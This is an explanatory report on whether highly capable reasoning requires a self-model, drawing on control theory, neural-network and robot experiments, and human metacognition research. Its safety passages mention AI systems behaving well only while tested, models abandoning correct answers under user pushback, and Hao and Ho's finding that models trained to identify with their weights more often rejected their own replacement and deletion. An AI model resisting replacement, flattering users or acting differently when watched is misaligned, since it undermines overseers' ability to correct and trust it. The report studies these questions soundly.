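# Whether highly capable reasoning requires an accurate self-model

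## What would it mean for reasoning to require a self-model?

A self-model is a system's representation of its own states, abilities, processes or future behaviour, which it uses to predict or control itself. People have self-models, but researchers disagree about whether a machine needs one to reason very well. Some hold that any strong reasoner must model its own thinking, because it has to judge how sure it is, fix its mistakes, plan its later steps, ration its effort and protect itself from harm. Others hold that a system could solve problems at the highest level without representing anything about itself.

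Both sides have easy examples, and Stockfish is one for the view that capable reasoning doesn't require a self-model. It is a free chess program that regularly wins the championships for chess programs and plays far better than any person. It tries out sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions with a neural network, which its developers trained on hundreds of billions of chess positions. When it searches to a fixed depth, it considers where the pieces stand, which moves the rules allow, and how good the later positions look. None of that describes Stockfish itself. The program has no record of being weak in some kind of endgame, or of being a program.

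Suppose a programmer has to fix a bug by the evening. She is quick with databases but slow with concurrency, meaning code in which several processes run at once and can interfere with one another. After an hour, she sees that this is a concurrency bug and asks a colleague for help. She has saved time by using a fact about herself. This kind of behavior is common. The 2024 article *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* reports that people look for more information when their confidence is low, whether or not their first answer was right.

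The two examples are compatible because chess is a closed game, while the programmer has an open-ended problem, a deadline and a colleague. They show that whether reasoning requires a self-model depends heavily on the task, the kind of self-knowledge, and what "require" means.

### The terms

The *solver* is whatever produces the answers or actions for a task. A *world model* is an internal representation that predicts what will happen in the solver's surroundings. Stockfish makes many of these predictions using the rules of chess, which determine what the board will look like after each move.

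The programmer's belief about concurrency belongs to her self-model, but it could also count as part of her world model, as a fact about a person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind for testing AI systems, remarks that this kind of self-knowledge might simply be a special case of world knowledge. The belief is still distinct in how it is used, since a colleague may hold the same belief about her, but only her own belief guides her work.

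*Self-monitoring* is a weaker requirement. A system monitors itself when it uses signals that vary with its own processing, such as uncertainty or a conflict between two candidate answers, whether or not it represents them as being about itself. For example, a spam filter that passes a message to a human whenever its score falls between 40% and 60% is monitoring itself, even though it contains no representation of itself.

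A *self-concept*, which the spam filter lacks, is a representation of a particular thing as oneself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes testing for one by telling a chatbot to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. To reply in German, the chatbot needs only the fact "I am an AI", or at least a trained habit of answering as if that were so.

Psychologists use *metacognition* to mean assessing one's own thinking, which they call monitoring, and acting on that assessment, which they call control. A student is monitoring when she notices that she isn't remembering her French verbs, and exercising control when she studies them for another half hour. The 2024 study *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help* notes that learners tend to spend more time on material they think they don't know. Burnell and colleagues add a third part, knowledge of one's own abilities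 and habits. The term therefore covers everything from the spam filter's threshold to a full description of oneself, and evidence for the simpler kinds of metacognition does not count as evidence for the more demanding ones.

This report uses two measures of confidence. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of success. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes it as the degree of association between accuracy and confidence. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as the 2026 review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* also stresses. Suppose two students each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Ann says she is 75%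 sure every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for finding her mistakes. Ben says 95% on every answer he gets right and 90% on every answer he gets wrong. He is badly overconfident, averaging nearly 94%, but anyone who knows this pattern can pick out all 25 errors.

Comparisons of sensitivity need a correction, because raw scores also reflect how good someone is at the task itself. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes the usual one, in which researchers estimate two quantities and take the ratio meta-d′/d′. The first, d′, measures how well a person does the task, and meta-d′ measures in the same units how well the person's confidence tracks success. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information behind the answers. A lower ratio means that some of that information is lost, and a higher one means that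 confidence draws on information the answers did not use.

### Language models and reasoning models

Much of the evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually make them. Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. In pretraining, they feed the network enormous amounts of text, split into tokens (words and pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable.

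The result is good at continuing text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, and can also give it a persona at this stage. In preference tuning, people or another model rate the network's answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. For mathematics and code, developers can instead use a program that checks each answer and gives a reward if it is correct.

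Each of these stages could contribute to a self-model, though none has one as its stated goal. The web contains a lot of text about language models, a model may learn what to call itself from fine-tuning examples, and rewarding right answers could favour any internal signal of uncertainty that helps produce them.

Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, which uses more computation for each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained away the whiteness of sugar. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. Its notes are in the first person, but the comparisons are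 all about these objects, not the model itself.

A chain of thought is not in itself a self-model, and it doesn't guarantee good self-assessment. Liu and colleagues report work in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made them worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### What a self-model can be about

A self-model may concern the solver's present confidence, general abilities, future choices, physical implementation, or identity. A solver can model one of these without modeling the others.

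The spam filter has only a signal of its present confidence. A tournament player may know her rating exactly, which is knowledge of general ability, and still fail to notice that tonight she is tired and misjudging every position. A smoker can predict with near certainty that he will smoke after dinner and have no idea how his brain produces this behavior. Even Stockfish has a little information about its physical implementation, since version 19 detects which features the computer's processor has and runs the code that suits them. This makes the program faster, but it doesn't give it an estimate of its own strength or any notion of being Stockfish.

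Language models can describe themselves fluently yet predict their own behavior poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved on nine tests, such as whether a model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back. They asked each model to forecast its own rates, then correlated the forecasts with the actual rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead predicted their behavior just as well, at 0.28. The models had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, but the experiment detected no additional knowledge of their own behavior.

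The same starting network can be trained to identify with different things. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five open-weight models and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was the single running process, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. Hao and Ho then asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself. The original models said yes less than 1% of the time, the "weights" versions 70% of the time, and the "process" versions never. A model's confidence or skill doesn't settle which answer is right, and there may be no fact that does, because people can copy a model and run the copies in parallel.

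### Three meanings of "require"

In the strictest sense, "reasoning requires a self-model" means that no solver of any kind could do without one. Only a proof could establish this claim, and a single counterexample would refute it. Stockfish is a counterexample for chess, because it plays without a self-model. In principle, a giant table that pairs each question with its answer could also handle any finite list of questions with fixed answers, and it would need information about itself only if the questions were about it. A defender of the strict claim therefore has to narrow it, for example to tasks in which the solver's own body or outputs change the outcome.

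The more plausible claim is that a solver with limited time, memory and data does worse without a self-model than with one. A table of answers for ordinary life would be impossibly large, so any real solver has to use its resources sparingly, and information about its own weak spots might be a good way to do that. The claim could be tested by running the same solver with and without this information, using the same resources each time, to see whether its score drops when the information is removed.

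Such a comparison also has to show that the gain comes from information about this solver, and not from better information about the problems. Blandfort and Pawar ran roughly this kind of control for prediction. Being given records of their own past behaviour helped models forecast the rest, with a correlation of 0.19. A separate model given the same records reached 0.28, so the models gained no advantage from being the subject of the records.

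Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including metacognition, and hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, though they say empirical work still has to demonstrate the link. Their framework scores only what a system accomplishes, not how, so a system might pass the metacognition tests by monitoring itself without having a self-concept.

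Finally, people sometimes mean only that training tends to produce a self-model, whether or not reasoning requires one. Language models also learn pop song lyrics from their training text, though they don't need them to do algebra. Testing this claim requires looking inside trained systems. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open models from 14 developers. In 13 of them, the internal representations distinguished the model's own messages from everyone else's. None of the other 12 could recognise their own earlier messages, but they are still working language models, so training often produces this distinction but doesn't always.

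Finding a self-model in a strong system is weak evidence that the system needs it. To find out, researchers have to remove the self-model and measure what happens. The best models' ability to describe what they are doesn't show that they have to know what they are. It is especially easy to make this inference about chatbots, because developers can train them to give such descriptions.

### Accurate enough for what?

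"Accurate" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the self-model gets everything about the solver right, including each future output, which no person's self-model comes close to doing. Or it can mean that the self-model is good enough for a particular use, which is a much lower standard and varies with the use.

The programmer can make the right decision with only a rough estimate of her own ability. Suppose asking her colleague takes 20 minutes and always works, while failing alone wastes three hours. If p is her chance of failing alone, she should ask whenever p × 180 is greater than 20, or when p is above about 11%. Her estimate only has to fall on the same side of that threshold as the true value. If p is really 60% and she puts it at 30%, she is off by 30 points but still correctly decides to ask. If p is really 15% and she puts it at 5%, she is off by only ten points but wrongly decides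 to work alone.

A proof that rules out complete self-models would therefore not rule out modest ones. People can reason with only rough self-knowledge, but that doesn't show they could reason without any.

### Why the answer matters

Some researchers have considered building powerful AI that does not know what it is. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Steven Byrnes, 2019), for example, proposes a question-answering system with no concept of "me". A system with no representation of itself as a thing in the world has no obvious reason to protect itself, or to behave well only while someone is testing it. Hao and Ho's results give some support to the worry that a system with a self-model might protect itself. Their training dialogues contained only statements about identity, with no preferences or intentions. Yet the versions that had learned "I am my weights" rejected a plan to replace and delete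 those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did.

If solvers with limited resources do worse without a self-model, then keeping a system ignorant of itself makes it less capable, and developers who do so may be overtaken by those who don't. It may also make the system less safe. In the anvil problem, an agent whose world model omits its own hardware could drop an anvil on that hardware without predicting any loss. If training merely tends to produce self-models, developers could remove one with little loss of capability, but further training might restore it.

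The answer also depends heavily on which kind of self-model is meant. Arguments that capable reasoning needs a self-model are mostly about a system's knowledge of its own confidence, abilities and later steps, while fears about self-models are mostly about its knowledge of its identity and physical implementation. A system with only the first kind of knowledge might be both highly capable and safely ignorant of what it is. But it would not stay ignorant if keeping good track of its own errors, together with everything it has read about AI, let it work out what sort of thing it is.

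## Why do some theories hold that general intelligence needs a self-model?

Most of these theories argue that a system needs a model of something to control it well. A strong reasoner has to control its own attention, body and later behaviour, so it needs a model of those too. Theorems support the first premise, although they prove less than people often assume. The step from modelling the world to modelling oneself relies mostly on small experiments with neural networks and robots.

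### The good regulator theorem

The first premise usually goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby considered regulators, meaning anything that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. Their examples include an airport control tower and a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant.

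Conant and Ashby call the system's events S, the regulator's responses R and the outcomes Z. They assume that each event has a fixed probability and that a fixed rule gives the outcome for each pair of event and response. A regulator specifies the probability of each response given each event. They measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome never varies and grows as outcomes spread out. The best regulator is the one that produces the lowest entropy.

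All of the best regulator's responses to the same event lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that on cold days it sometimes heats a room, which gives 20°C, and sometimes does nothing, which gives 12°C. In one direction, shifting a little probability between the two responses would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower their entropy, so the regulator wasn't the best. A designer can therefore keep just one response to each event without loss, which leaves a function from events to responses, such as "cold: heat; mild: do nothing; hot: cool". Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

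That is a very weak sense of "model". The function may give the same response to every event, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, and a regulator that always does the same thing hasn't obviously modelled anything. Conant and Ashby also concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". They measure success by low entropy, so a heater that keeps a room at a constant 50°C counts as perfectly successful.

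The theorem doesn't concern self-models, because Conant and Ashby define S as the events in the system outside the regulator. For example, a thermostat's function has entries for cold, mild and hot weather, but none for a worn switch in the thermostat.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers systems that regulate themselves, as an animal does when it keeps its body temperature in a safe range. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret each of its internal states as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs update consistently as new input arrives. The beliefs are about the environment even when the agent is regulating itself, and they may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator under this definition, with one "belief" that never changes.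 So neither theorem shows that a self-model is necessary or guarantees much of a world model.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved a much stronger result about world models. If an agent does nearly as well as the best possible agent on all goals up to some length, where each goal is a sequence of subgoals, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state.

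The proof works out what an agent has learned about its environment from the goals it chooses. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door 100 times, and each push has the same unknown probability of opening it. Before it starts, the robot must commit to one of two goals, "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times". A competent robot picks the likelier goal. An experimenter can repeat this choice for every k and note where the robot switches from one goal to the other. If it switches at k = 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The experimenter can estimate this probability from the choices alone, although the robot never reports it and may not store it in a recognisable form.

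For a transition with true probability p, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of subgoals in sequence and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best success rate. With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. With n = 10,001 it is at most 0.7 points. Longer goals therefore demand a more accurate world model. Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

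They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment.

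The result can extend to the agent's body. If the state includes a robot's joint angles and battery charge, the reconstructed model covers those too. But the model gives the probability of the next state *given* an action. It doesn't specify which action the agent will take, how sure the agent is, or how it makes decisions. The result also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out permanent damage because a robot can't return from it to a working state. Knowledge of its own hardware would probably matter most to a robot in that case.

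A related theorem comes closer to requiring a self-model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent that performs well on average must remember any difference in its past that reverses the right bet. Suppose a robot must predict whether it will reach a charger across the building. Its chance of getting there is 90% if its battery is sound and 10% if a fall yesterday damaged the battery, and its current sensor readings are the same either way. If both cases are equally common and the robot's memory doesn't distinguish them, its prediction will be right half the time. A robot that remembered the fall would be right 90% of the time, so forgetting reduces the achievable success rate by 44% (1 − 0.5/0.9).

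This does show necessity, but only for tasks where the answer depends on a fact about the solver. As Nayebi remarks, no such theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between states when the difference never affects whether it meets its goals, and the best move in a chess position doesn't depend on the state of Stockfish. The robot also doesn't have to represent the battery as *its own*, since the mathematics would be the same if the fault were in the building's lift.

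### Modelling one's own attention

Neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory applies the argument about control to thinking. He defines attention as the process in which signals compete for the brain's limited computing resources. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls this competition better when it has a simplified model of it. They compare this model, the attention schema, to the body schema, the brain's rough model of the body. *Illusionism Big and Small* argues that the brain needs a model of the arm to control how it moves and grasps things, and may need a model of attention for much the same reason. The theory is mainly about why people believe they have subjective experience, but its claim about control can be tested separately.

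Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, built an agent that learned to catch a falling ball. It saw clearly only inside a small movable spotlight, with visual noise everywhere else. The "schema" was an extra input that showed where the spotlight was. The agent learned the game with this input, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the input off after training. That isn't very surprising, since most networks do badly without an input they have learned to rely on. They also trained an agent without the schema from the start, and it learned poorly even though its other inputs contained enough information in principle. This is better evidence, but it shows only that a small network learns better with an input that tracks where its spotlight is.

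After testing control of attention, researchers turned to cooperation. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) in which groups of agents coordinated best when each had a schema that helped to control its attention. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano adapted that design in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), using transformer attention, the mechanism in most language models that calculates how much weight to give each part of the input. Their networks learned to sort pictures, such as golf balls from garbage trucks, and some also learned to predict their own attention. The researchers then trained "receiver" networks to judge whether an attention pattern had been recorded from a "sender" network or was a scrambled copy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

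| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema helped somewhat in the receiver and much more in the sender. It mainly made a network easier for others to read. It made no detectable difference to sorting pictures, the only task here that a network did alone.

In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner stayed cautious. Farrell and colleagues take this to mean that the network with a schema had become predictable to the other.

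The problem with this comparison is that the networks with a schema also had a component that switched off some of their attention scores, so the receivers saw sparser patterns, which may be easier to tell from scrambled ones. Farrell and colleagues found that the schema didn't help networks switch to a second picture-sorting task, so the added complexity isn't useful for everything. But a fairer control would keep the component that thins out attention and remove only the self-prediction.

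Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested self-prediction more directly in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, and trained some of them to also predict the activity of their own internal units. For the digits, they varied the internal layer from 64 to 512 units and the weight on self-prediction from 1 to 50, and trained each version ten times. The self-predicting networks became simpler. Their final weights clustered more tightly, and an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses fell as the weight on self-prediction rose.

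But they didn't become more accurate at recognising digits. Most scored about the same as the ordinary networks, which were already close to 100%, and the two smallest sizes broke down when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50. The self-model was also very limited. In the digit networks, the output layer receives the internal layer's activity directly, so it could "predict" that activity by copying it. Nothing in the network used the predictions, and removing those outputs, as the researchers did before measuring complexity, wouldn't change how a network classifies a digit. Self-prediction helped shape the networks during training, but it was far from a self-model that guides reasoning.

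Some later accounts claim more than this result shows. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues say Premakumar and colleagues showed that such networks become better at predicting others, but the experiments contained no other networks to predict. Normandale and colleagues also cite 2026 findings that frontier language models monitor and adjust their own attention during tasks. If those findings are correct, training sometimes produces something like an attention schema without anyone designing it, though that doesn't show that the models need one.

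The network experiments support the idea that an attention schema is useful, mainly in cooperation. The evidence that people have one may well be good, but it doesn't show that every capable reasoner must have one.

### Robots that recover from damage

A robot's body is much easier to model than its attention. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that began without a model of how its parts fitted together. It moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and kept several simulated bodies that could explain the readings. It then chose movements for which these simulations predicted different readings, so that the results would show which were more accurate. Once it had a good simulation, it used it to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model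 and found a different gait.

*Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, describes a six-legged robot that solved a similar problem without working out which leg was broken. Before the robot went into use, a computer simulated its undamaged body and stored a map of about 13,000 ways of walking, each with a predicted speed. After the robot was damaged, it tried the most promising gait. If that was slower than predicted, it lowered its predictions for similar gaits and tried another, until it found one that was good enough, which took less than two minutes.

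The second robot's map counts as a self-model because it represents what the robot can do and the robot uses it to control itself, so the robot is not a counterexample to the need for one. Unlike Bongard's self-model, which describes the robot's structure, the map describes the robot's abilities. The map also came from a simulation of the robot's body, so a detailed model of the body existed on the developers' computer. The comparison does show that a self-model can leave out the cause of a problem and be wrong about most abilities just after an injury, as long as the robot keeps correcting it.

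A robot with neither kind of model could still try random gaits until one worked. That might be fine for a machine with two joints, but the number of possible movements grows very quickly as joints are added. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu et al., 2022) compared robots that planned with a self-model to robots that learned directly from trial and error. The advantage of the self-model correlated closely with the number of independent ways the robot could move (R² = 0.90). This is fairly good evidence that body models become more useful as bodies become more complicated. It is less clear what it implies for a system that proves theorems and has no body.

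### Minsky and Metzinger

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that one thing is a model of another, for a given person, to the extent that the person can use it to answer questions about the other. People can answer many questions about themselves, such as whether they could lift a suitcase, without running an experiment, so they must have a model of themselves. The argument is sound, but it makes a self-model necessary only for a reasoner that faces such questions.

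In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed a different design, with an "A-brain" that deals with the world and a "B-brain" that watches only the A-brain. The B-brain could notice that the A-brain was repeating itself and interrupt it, even without understanding the A-brain's task. That would be useful, but it is only self-monitoring, and a program can do a simple version of it by counting repeated steps.

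The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only self-models that people can't recognise as models and so take to be themselves. In his account, the model helps a person distinguish changes she caused from those she didn't and include herself in her plans. Much of his evidence comes from unusual human cases, such as people who feel a limb that is no longer there. These cases help explain how people work, but they don't compare people with an equally capable thinker that lacks a self-model.

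### Bennett's three orders of self

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, claims that general intelligence requires a self-model. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026) defines three orders of self and gives a theorem about behaviour for each, though its broader subject is consciousness.

A first-order self marks whether the system caused an event or only observed it. This matters for learning causes, because a falling barometer is evidence of coming rain unless the observer pushed the needle down herself. Bennett's theorem assumes that a system can do better by treating the two kinds of event differently even when they look identical, and that its actions depend only on its internal state. The internal state must therefore record which kind of event occurred. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion nearly restates its assumption, and a single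 bit per event would satisfy the requirement.

A second-order self is a model of how a listener interprets the speaker. In the theorem, a speaker must send one bit to a listener who either reads messages literally or flips them, with equal probability. A speaker that can't use a test message succeeds at most half the time, while one that can always succeeds. But a very short program would also always succeed by sending a 1 as a test and flipping its message if the listener reads the test as 0. The program only needs to know how the listener reads messages. Either the task doesn't require a second-order self, or a program this simple has one.

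A system with a third-order self can bind its future self. Bennett illustrates this with a game in which one player can give up some of its payoff to remove its own option to cheat, before the other player decides whether to trust it. Two rational players can reach trust only if this move is available and the sacrifice is small enough. Bennett says the move requires a third-order self, but a program that always gives up the payoff to remove its cheating option would make the same move.

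In his simulations, when the listener's code differed from the one the speaker had assumed, speakers that sent no test messages got through 18.5% of the time. Two well-chosen test messages raised this to 92.6%, compared with 96.1% for a speaker that knew the code. In the trust game, silence and non-binding promises never produced trust, while binding commitments produced it in 44% of one-round games and 95% of five-round games. In the third simulation, among hypotheses that fit the same data, choosing the one that left the most future possibilities open generalised better than choosing the shortest. That may be an important result about learning, but none of the three simulations measures what a system with a self-model loses when the self-model is removed.

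One variant also weakens the claim about trust. When some systems kept their promises and others lied, a promise alone produced trust in 63% of one-round games, because it was now evidence of honesty. Binding moves did better in games of two or more rounds. Trust can therefore arise without a binding move if the other player has some reason to believe promises.

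## Can people reason well while judging their own reasoning badly?

People can do a task well while judging their own performance on it badly, at least when the task is short and well defined. Psychologists have found this by comparing people who are equally good at a task but differ in how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They have also tested patients whose brain damage weakened this judgment but not their performance on the task. These studies come closer than Bennett's simulations to measuring what a reasoner loses when part of its self-model fails. However, no participant had lost all self-knowledge, and most of the tasks gave participants no chance to use the self-knowledge they had.

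### Separating skill from self-assessment

Raw scores for metacognitive sensitivity partly reflect skill at the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer. She is right only by chance, so she can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

One solution is to adjust the task's difficulty so that everyone succeeds equally often. A computer makes the task slightly harder after two right answers in a row and slightly easier after each mistake. The difficulty settles where two right answers in a row are about as likely as not, which happens when a person gets roughly 71% right (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). Researchers can then compare people's confidence without worrying that some found the task easier.

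The other solution is the correction described earlier, the ratio meta-d′/d′. Suppose people must say which of two circles contains more dots. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often a person answers "left" when left is correct, F is how often she answers "left" when right is correct, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who is right 71% of the time on both sides has a d′ of 0.55 − (−0.55) = 1.1.

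Cara and Dan both have a d′ of 1.1, and both say they are "sure" about 46% of their right answers. Cara is also sure about 21% of her wrong answers. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern for someone who bases her confidence on all the evidence behind her answers, so her meta-d′ is 1.1 and her ratio is 1. Dan is sure about 33% of his wrong answers. An ideal judge of her own answers would show that pattern if her d′ were 0.55, which would make her right about 61% of the time, so Dan's meta-d′ is 0.55 and his ratio is 0.5. He compares dots as well as Cara does, but his confidence reflects only half of the information behind his answers.

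A low ratio can have different causes. Fleming and Lau point out that Dan would get the same score if he had good evidence about his answers but kept changing how confident he had to be before calling himself "sure". Researchers now apply these measures to language models, where the same ambiguity arises.

### Equal scores, unequal insight

In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, Fleming, Weil and colleagues (2010) tested 32 healthy people. On each trial, a person saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch that stood out, and rated their confidence from one to six. The computer kept everyone's accuracy between 70% and 74%.

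Their insight varied much more. The measure of insight is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. Each person's scores on two halves of the data were similar (r = 0.69), so the differences weren't just noise.

People with more insight also tended to have more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, but this result is less certain. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 measures and compared scores between days in 70 people tested over six days. With 400 trials, odd and even trials gave nearly the same scores, but the reliability of meta-d′/d′ from one day to another was only 0.42. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 with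 brain volume would appear as about 0.32 (0.5 × √0.42), even if the brain measurements were perfect. The measure from the 2010 study was somewhat more reliable between days, but none of the 17 exceeded 0.75. Rahnev warns that researchers may need very large samples to relate such scores to brain structure, and the 2010 study had only 32 people.

The finding that equally accurate people differ in insight doesn't depend on the brain scans. But some of the people with poor insight may have judged their answers badly only on the day they were tested. Average confidence was much steadier than insight, with a reliability above 0.86, so confidence seems to be a more stable trait than the ability to judge one's own answers.

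### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Studying people with brain damage allows a stronger test, because it can show whether the prefrontal cortex contributes to insight or merely correlates with it. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients who had lost tissue in the prefrontal cortex, 11 patients with damage to the temporal lobe, and 19 healthy people. Surgeons had operated on the patients for tumours, epilepsy or both.

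Every participant did two tasks of 200 trials each. In one, they judged which of two circles contained more dots. In the other, they studied lists of 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied from each pair. They rated their confidence after every answer.

| | Dots: % correct | Dots: meta-d′/d′ | Words: meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal patients | 65.9 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
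| Temporal-lobe patients | 65.6 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy people | 64.6 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

When the prefrontal patients judged their answers about dots, they lost about half of the available information, so their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. They judged their memory normally, and their average confidence was normal on both tasks.

The computer adjusted the difficulty of the dots task to make the patients as accurate as healthy people, so their matching scores are weak evidence that the patients' skill was intact. Stronger evidence is that the patients didn't need noticeably easier questions. The circles differed by an average of 3.7 dots for them and 3.5 for healthy people.

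Seven patients is very few, and their damage extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. The difference from healthy people was clear (p = 0.001), but the difference from the temporal-lobe patients was borderline (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that judging one's perception might be harder than judging one's memory, in which case mild damage to a single general ability could produce the same pattern. They think this is less likely because the two tasks were so similar.

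Magnetic pulses can temporarily disrupt the same part of the brain in healthy people. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a review, cites studies in which disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their answers without making the answers worse. But Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) failed to replicate an early result of this kind, so these studies add only a little to the evidence from patients.

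The main limitation of these experiments is that participants couldn't act on their confidence. They got no feedback, and they couldn't skip a question, look again or ask someone else. A person with no insight could therefore score as well as a person with perfect insight, even though insight may be useful elsewhere. By contrast, the programmer who asked a colleague for help saved time only by acting on what she knew about herself.

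### Blindsight

In blindsight, damage to the brain's main visual area leaves people blind in part of their visual field, yet they can still answer some questions about what is there. *Visual Capacity in the Hemianopic Field Following a Restricted Occipital Ablation* (Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues, 1974) describes a patient, D.B., who could point to lights in his blind area and tell an X from an O, though he insisted he was guessing.

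Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, asked another patient, G.Y., to bet on his answers. He was right about 70% of the time in his blind area, but often bet little when he was right. Unlike the people judging dots, he could use accurate confidence to win more money. Misjudging his answers reduced his winnings but didn't make the answers any worse.

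Blindsight shows that a brain can extract information and use it to answer questions without the person knowing. But it is a weak model for highly capable reasoning, because people with blindsight detect much less in the blind area than a sighted person would, and they seldom act on what is there unless someone asks them to guess. Some researchers also think that these patients have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing.

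### False accounts of one's own reasons

Healthy people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most of them didn't mention the swinging cord when explaining how they did it.

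Nisbett and Wilson also asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about why people do things, which an outside observer could apply just as well. Similarly, the language models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour no better than they could have from a general idea of AI agents.

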